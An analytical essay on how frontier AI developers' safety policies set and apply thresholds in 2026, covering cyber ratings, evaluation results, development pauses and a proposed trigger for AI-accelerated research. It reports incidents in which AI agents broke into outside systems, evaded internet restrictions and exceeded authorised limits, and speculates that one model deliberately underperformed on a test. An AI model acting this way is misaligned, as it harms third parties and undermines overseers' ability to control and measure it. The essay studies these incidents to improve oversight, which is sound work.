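On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity on its own scale, again as a precaution. The safeguards included automated monitoring and restricting advanced uses to vetted people. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.5 High in April.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached Critical. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI declared the model Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

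A Critical rating was supposed to halt development until OpenAI had specified its safeguards. But *Path to Astra* shows that OpenAI had resumed its largest planned training run on 28 August, four days before it declared the rating. This is consistent with the framework if OpenAI had settled on its safeguards by then. The uncertain finding of 7 August was therefore the trigger that interrupted work, while the firm finding in September mainly determined who could use the model.

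### Mythos Preview, without a cyber threshold

Anthropic released no comparable ratings, because its policy had no cyber threshold. The two companies' models can still be compared on the simulated 32-step network attack, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses to test them. Anterola and colleagues give these results:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed | Developer's cyber rating |
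|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | High |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | High |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | None |

The two figures for Mythos Preview come from different evaluations. In April the institute reported 3 successes in 10 attempts, and Anterola and colleagues use the 6 in 10 from a later evaluation. The figures need not conflict, because each evaluation had only ten attempts, and a true success rate between about 26 and 65 per cent would be consistent with both.

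The average of 22 steps probably belongs with the April result of three complete attacks in ten attempts. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 steps in total. Six complete attacks would account for 192 of them, so the four failed attempts would have averaged only 7 steps, far fewer than weaker models completed. With three complete attacks, the seven failed attempts would have averaged about 18.

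Anterola and colleagues say Mythos Preview substantially exceeded GPT-5.5, but in April it had 3 successes against GPT-5.5's 2, which is hardly a difference. Even with 6 against 2, two equally capable models would produce a gap at least that large about 17 per cent of the time.

The table casts doubt on the paper's description of OpenAI's response to GPT-5.5 as a commitment that worked, with a condition set in advance and a result that clearly met it. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.3-Codex the same rating, although that model had not completed a single attack. The paper's proposed minimum, which requires at least one completed attack, would have been met two months after OpenAI made that judgement.

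Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but it restricted its model more tightly than the company that had one. Outsiders could not have relied on this beforehand, though, and they could not have accused Anthropic of breaking a promise if it had released the model to everyone.

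### The pauses of 2026

Stopping work is the most drastic response a safety policy can require. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work, mostly after their models had acted outside their permitted limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses. Reuters and the Press Trust of India reported on the decisions in September.

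| Announced | Company | What it stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cyber |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and the riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests |
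| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got around internet restrictions on 20 September |
| 28 September (press report) | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

The Associated Press instead linked OpenAI's September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

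Only the pause of 7 August followed from a threshold the company had published. The other pauses were responses to how models behaved, while the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks concern what models can do. The closest threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems with extensive access that could plausibly carry out sabotage. The planned response is to describe the risk and the monitoring in Anthropic's Risk Reports, and it does not include a pause. In April 2026, Anthropic had added a sentence clarifying that it could pause whenever it saw fit, but this doesn't commit the company to pausing.

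The companies deserve credit for stopping when no rule required it. Still, outsiders could not have known in advance what would be serious enough to cause a pause, how long it would last or what would end it. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic's later delay in training had no written trigger either.

An incident trigger would be easier to write than a capability threshold. It could read: "If a model gains access to a computer outside its authorised scope, the developer shall stop training that model with internet access within 24 hours, and shall not resume until an outside evaluator has confirmed the cause." The victim can often verify the event. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. An incident trigger can't replace a capability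 threshold, because it fires only after something has gone wrong. But it would catch a model that the capability tests had missed, and a false alarm from a harmless misconfiguration would cause a tolerable delay of a few days.

### Whether ambiguity should have counted

According to Anthropic, the science of evaluation was not ready when its models approached the weapons thresholds. In February 2026, the company called the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models did too well on quick tests for it to argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Stronger models were released before longer studies could finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but its uncertainty about the risk left it with a weak case.

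For its trials with experts, Anthropic had set a doubling of scores on written protocols as a warning sign. Anterola and colleagues report that scores rose by a factor of 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no margins of error, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

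However, some of the ambiguity came from Anthropic's own drafting. Better laboratory science would not have settled what "significantly help" meant, but the company could have made it clearer in 2023 or 2024 by specifying a trial, a baseline and a result.

Critics argue that ambiguity itself should have set off the triggers, and that a developer should restrict a system once it looks potentially dangerous, even if the danger is uncertain. Newman and colleagues make a milder argument, asking for thresholds with adequate margins of safety and saying that refusing a release must be one of the possible responses.

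At the lower biological thresholds, Anthropic and OpenAI largely did what these critics want. The criticism is stronger at the higher threshold, CB-2. Anterola and colleagues record that Anthropic found it "less clear" that it could rule out CB-2 for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but did not treat either model as having crossed that threshold. In 2025, it had activated the CB-1 trigger because of similar doubts. The safeguards planned for the higher levels were also much harder to meet. The evidence may have differed too, but we would expect this pattern when a burdensome response leads a company to require stronger proof.

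If the critics' rule applied to every threshold, any ambiguity that available tests couldn't remove would require a halt until someone invented a better test. Some critics would welcome that. But a drafter who wants the parties to accept the rule should have ambiguity trigger measures they can tolerate for years, such as classifiers and restricted access.

### Thresholds based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, so that a careful company does not have to compete with others that set theirs higher. For misuse, they start from the harm a model can be expected to cause in a year. They calculate it separately for each kind of attack:

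expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. In one example, there are an assumed 80 million attempts a year to steal online accounts through fake messages. Ten per cent succeed and do $10,000 of damage each, for a total of $80 billion. If AI raised the number of attempts to 84 million and the success rate to 10.5 per cent, the total would be $88.2 billion, so AI would have added $8.2 billion.

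They then adjust for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1. Restricted access counts as less, and publishing the weights can count as more, since users can then remove the safeguards. For a model like Mythos Preview with public access, they estimate about $68 billion of added harm a year. To get below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the public-access level.

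The researchers acknowledge that nearly every number in the calculation is uncertain. The baseline of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the figures for each kind of attack to add up to that baseline, and they estimated the release factors themselves. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders. Almost three quarters of the added harm comes from simple attacks such as fraudulent emails, where AI probably helps defenders most. Even if defenders prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain.

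The $1 billion reference figure is a bigger problem. Anterola and colleagues take it from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, but they compare it with a yearly total. It is only 0.2 per cent of their cybercrime baseline. A translation tool that made fraudulent emails slightly more convincing might add that much, so the figure would flag many ordinary products. Perhaps for this reason, their proposed cyber trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They use those only to explain why it matters when a model first completes the simulated attack.

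They could not set even a provisional threshold for biological weapons, because there is no usable data for any of the three terms in the formula. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these figures, but they have no record of attacks to check them against, whereas cyber researchers can correct a bad estimate using records of real break-ins.

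No single test fills the gap. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If planning already succeeds 80 per cent of the time, perfect advice on it can raise the overall chance by at most a quarter, whereas perfect advice on a stage that succeeds 2 per cent of the time could raise it up to fiftyfold. But the available tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already score highly. They measure much less of the hands-on stages, where failure is more likely. The calculation also understates the risk if it assumes only one way through a stage, because an attacker who fails by one route may succeed by another.

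They therefore describe a threshold that somebody could complete later. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulations. The trigger would fire if the increase in the chance of success were above a set level, such as a doubling, "at the 90th percentile" of the simulations. Taken literally, this means a 10 per cent chance of a doubling is enough. The novice trial's 13 per cent would meet that standard for a single laboratory task. A reader who took the phrase to mean 90 per cent confidence in a doubling would need far stronger evidence, so the drafter should say which is meant. The trigger would also require the help to be concentrated at the difficult hands-on stages, and nobody has yet published the estimates needed to check that.

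## A worked example: a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such a threshold is harder to write than a cyber threshold, because nobody has seen the event before and most of the evidence is inside the companies.

### The event

This trigger is meant to fire when AI has made AI progress so much faster that safety work can't keep up. Anterola and colleagues note that defences built for older models might fail against newer ones, and that rapid progress could make new models harder to understand and control. They base their threshold for cyberattacks on expected harm, but not this one, because the speed-up could lead to many different harms and has no precedent. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic warned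 investors that its models might improve faster than it could develop and test safety measures.

The plain sentence contains two claims, that progress is faster and that AI is the cause, and some readers will care about only one of them. If progress is faster, a government worried about cyberattacks has less time to prepare, whatever the cause. Someone who fears a feedback loop, in which each model helps to build a better one sooner, needs to know the cause, because extra computing power alone doesn't create such a loop. Anthropic is trying to detect the loop. In July 2026, it wrote that its threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

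### How the wording changed

Anthropic has defined the threshold in several ways:

| Date | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | At the lower of two levels, fully automate entry-level AI research. At the higher, dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| February 2026 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, compared with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
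| July 2026 | Also double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without such help |

The first definition concerned a job, so Anthropic had to judge whether a model could do it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but acknowledged that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) later reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also noted that the risk report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, such as internal tests and a staff survey.

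The February 2026 definition used a speed instead of a job, but readers could take it to mean that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified in April that the speed was that of progress in capabilities. In its example, each year developers normally use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' gains in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling research effort might achieve far less.

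The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose progress would have slowed from 15 points a year on some index to 7 without AI, but AI keeps it at 15. Under the April definition, AI has more than doubled the rate, although nobody would notice anything unusual. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because a steady pace might continue. The July wording requires progress to reach 30 points a year. This threshold is harder to meet, but outsiders can check it, whereas nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

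OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a number and a fixed baseline. A model is Critical if it causes a "generational" improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework says only that AI progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", so whoever applies the trigger has to choose both the number and the baseline period.

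Anterola and colleagues show that the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds can amount to the same extra progress. At twice the normal rate, a developer makes two years of progress in one year, so it gains an extra year. At five times the normal rate, it makes 15 months of progress in three months, which is also an extra year. They propose the second threshold, five times the normal rate for at least three months, as a minimum for the whole industry. But a developer whose rate of progress doubled and stayed there would gain an extra year every year without setting off that trigger.

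### Four possible indicators

| Indicator | Recent figure at Anthropic | Main gap | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 90% in September 2026 | Code is only part of research | An auditor with access to the code |
| Share of research that AI "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Leaves out AI that assists people | Outsiders who rate a sample of projects |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 times | People misjudge their own productivity | Nobody, without a controlled trial |
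| Slope of a public capability index | About 1.9 times the earlier slope, on Anthropic's own version of the index | The public index leaves out unreleased models, and neither version shows the cause | Anyone, for released models |

The code share is close to its ceiling, so it couldn't rise much with a further speed-up, but the volume of code has no ceiling. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that each engineer's daily output in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The figure appears in a share prospectus, where a false statement could be expensive. Thomas Kwa, in an analysis that some of his METR colleagues dispute, considers the case where the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. In that case, if coding used to take half of the time, even instant coding could only double the useful output.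 An increase of 45 times suggests that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the extra code adds little.

The share of research that AI leads sounds closer to the event. Anthropic reported in September that it had risen from under 1 per cent in February, but its own models made the ratings. Independent experts could check them by rating a random sample of projects without seeing the models' answers. This indicator would still have missed the start of the speed-up. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and found that its models had been improving faster since October 2025, largely because people used AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

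In METR's informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Capabilities were improving at only about twice the earlier rate. The two figures can both be right. If 55 per cent of model development time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the rest on training runs that it can't shorten, development as a whole is about twice as fast.

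The staff may also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. METR criticised Anthropic's earlier survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions. The choice of average can also decide whether the trigger fires. A forum post by wunan quotes one set of estimates from Anthropic's heaviest users of AI, with a median of 2 and a mean above 3. A trigger set at 2.5 would fire on the mean but not on the median.

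A capability index is the best of the four for measuring speed because it tracks what models can do and a third party can calculate it. The other three are more useful as evidence of the cause.

### Testing for a break in the trend

The method that Anterola and colleagues propose has three steps. They first measure progress, preferably with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. They then fit a straight line to a company's scores over a fixed past period, such as 2024, and take its slope as the baseline. If the period moved forward each year, the baseline would rise along with progress, and a steady acceleration might never stand out. Finally, they compare the company's newest leading model with one released at least three months earlier:

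rate = (new score − earlier score) ÷ years between releases

The trigger fires if this rate is at least five times the baseline.

They tried it on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude 3 Opus scored 122 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 357 days later, scored 138, which gives a baseline of 16.4 points a year. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161. That is 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline, so the trigger did not fire. Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175 to fire it.

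A more sensitive alarm would fire when a new score is further above the old trend than chance would usually explain. Suppose scores have been rising by 15 points a year and the pace doubles. New scores would then pull away from the old trend by 15 points a year. If scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, an alarm set two standard deviations above the trend would fire once the gap reached 4 points, after about three months.

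The published scores scatter somewhat more. A line through the scores of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 rises 13.5 points a year, and the standard deviation around it is about 2.4 points. The alarm also can't use a score until somebody publishes it. METR learned of an Anthropic model that had finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased in early November. The last row below assumes four months from the end of training to release and one more for scoring.

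| | Assumed scatter of 2.0 | Computed scatter of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess needed for an alarm | 4.0 points | 4.8 points |
| Time until the average new model reaches it | 3.2 months | 3.9 months |
| Time until a new model has a 95% chance of reaching it | 5.8 months | 7.0 months |
| The same, with the delay for release and scoring | 10.8 months | 12.0 months |

After 12 months at double speed, the developer has already made an extra year of progress. The alarm may come even later if no new model is ready to be scored.

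On Anthropic's actual scores, this alarm would not have fired for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which was 3.2 points above the line. It would have fired in April for Mythos Preview, which was 9.9 points above. That 9.9-point gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because three scores are very few to estimate a trend and its scatter from. Allowing for this, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11 per cent of the time.

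### More computing power, and models nobody outside can see

The alarm can fire because a developer bought more chips. Suppose an unusually large training run gives one model an extra 6 points, enough to set off the alarm even though AI has not sped up research. If the pace is otherwise unchanged, a model finished six months later will still be about 6 points above the old trend. If the pace has doubled, it will be another 7.5 points higher. Waiting for a second model can therefore distinguish a single jump from faster progress, but not if the developer's computing power keeps growing faster than before.

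To settle that, someone has to look at the company's records. METR did, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious objection to full disclosure, since a trigger meant to give people more time shouldn't help other developers speed up.

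Anterola and colleagues suggest that the cause of faster progress may not matter, because faster progress increases other risks either way. They are probably right if the trigger has a mild consequence, such as more frequent testing. But a restriction on using AI for research makes less sense if AI isn't causing the speedup.

The public record can also hide a real acceleration. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only released models could reasonably conclude that there was a single jump at Mythos and no change in the trend. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A developer could also avoid setting off the trigger by delaying a release, so the trigger should measure time from the end of training.

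The trigger could also miss the real event if its benchmarks are saturated. A model that goes from 96 to 98 per cent on a test has halved its errors but gained only two points. The Epoch index can still track progress as long as some of its tests remain difficult, but somebody has to keep adding harder ones, and each addition could change the slope.

### Anthropic says the threshold is met

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just under 2, and that it thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained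 doubling.

METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's scores had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range from 1.5 to 2.8. The whole range is above 1, so progress had almost certainly sped up. But the range runs from well below 2 to well above it, so even a year of scores that included unreleased models could not show whether the rate had doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

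On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a revised share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy allows this because it applies to a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Including expectations partly solves the problem of delay, since the research is already months old by the time scores show faster progress. In an earlier revision of the prospectus, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed past accelerations only after they happened.

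But an expectation is harder to verify than a score. The prospectus did not specify which future models Anthropic meant or how fast it expected progress to become, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the redacted evidence. Anthropic has promised further reports.

The declaration also exposed a gap in the policy. The day before, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the declaration concerns the company's rate of progress and the system card concerns one model. But some of the policy's duties, including its conditional delays and the automatic outside review of heavily redacted reports, depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which the policy defines as crossing this threshold. It is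 unclear which of those duties apply when the company has met the threshold but no particular model has. The drafter should have specified whether the trigger applies to a model or a developer.

Under its policy for this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and fund ambitious security research. The policy does not require the company to finish any of this before using its models for research.

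### A model clause

The clause below makes the developer the subject and has two levels. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder consequences may make sense. The numbers are illustrative.

1. *Scoring.* Within 14 days of finishing the training of a model that outperforms its earlier ones, the developer shall give the evaluator access to it, whether or not it plans a release. The evaluator shall score the model on a named edition of the index, with a fixed budget per task, and date the score by the day training ended.
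2. *Baseline.* The baseline is the straight line that best fits the scores of the developer's leading models from March 2024 to September 2025. It does not move.
3. *First level.* If a score is more than two standard deviations above the baseline, the developer shall log all work that AI does on future models. Within seven days, it shall also give the evaluator its forecasts and its records of computing power, staff and AI use.
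4. *Second level.* The evaluator shall estimate the developer's rate of progress over the past six months and the next six. If it finds at least a 20 per cent chance that either rate is double the baseline rate or more, the developer shall stop using its newest models for research on their successors. It may resume when the evaluator confirms that the logs are complete and that staff can stop any of this work.
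5. *Cause.* The second level does not apply if the evaluator finds that computing power or staff numbers explain most of the increase.
6. *Deadline.* If the evaluator has not decided within 90 days of the first level, the second level applies until it does.
7. *Publication.* The evaluator shall publish its estimate and its decision. The developer may redact evidence, but neither of these.
8. *Fallback.* If the index ends, or if leading models score above 90 per cent on most of its tests, the evaluator shall choose a replacement within 60 days and rescore the baseline models on it. The first level applies in the meantime.

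The 20 per cent figure follows from the cost rule if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. If METR's uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, its estimate implies about a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic's rate had at least doubled, so the second level would apply. If the drafter instead required the whole 95 per cent range to be above 2, the second level would not apply until the estimate reached about 2.5.

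Anthropic's published scores would have set off the first level for Mythos Preview by 7 April 2026, and the evaluator would have had to decide by early July, four months before Anthropic declared the threshold met. But it is easy to choose numbers that fit a known record, so the clause might do worse on the next acceleration.

Its weakest part is the judgement about cause. METR had interviews, internal data and 11 weeks, and it still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A developer that wanted to avoid the second level could argue that its new chips explained the increase. Two competent evaluators could read the same records and disagree about that, and the public would have no figures to judge between them.
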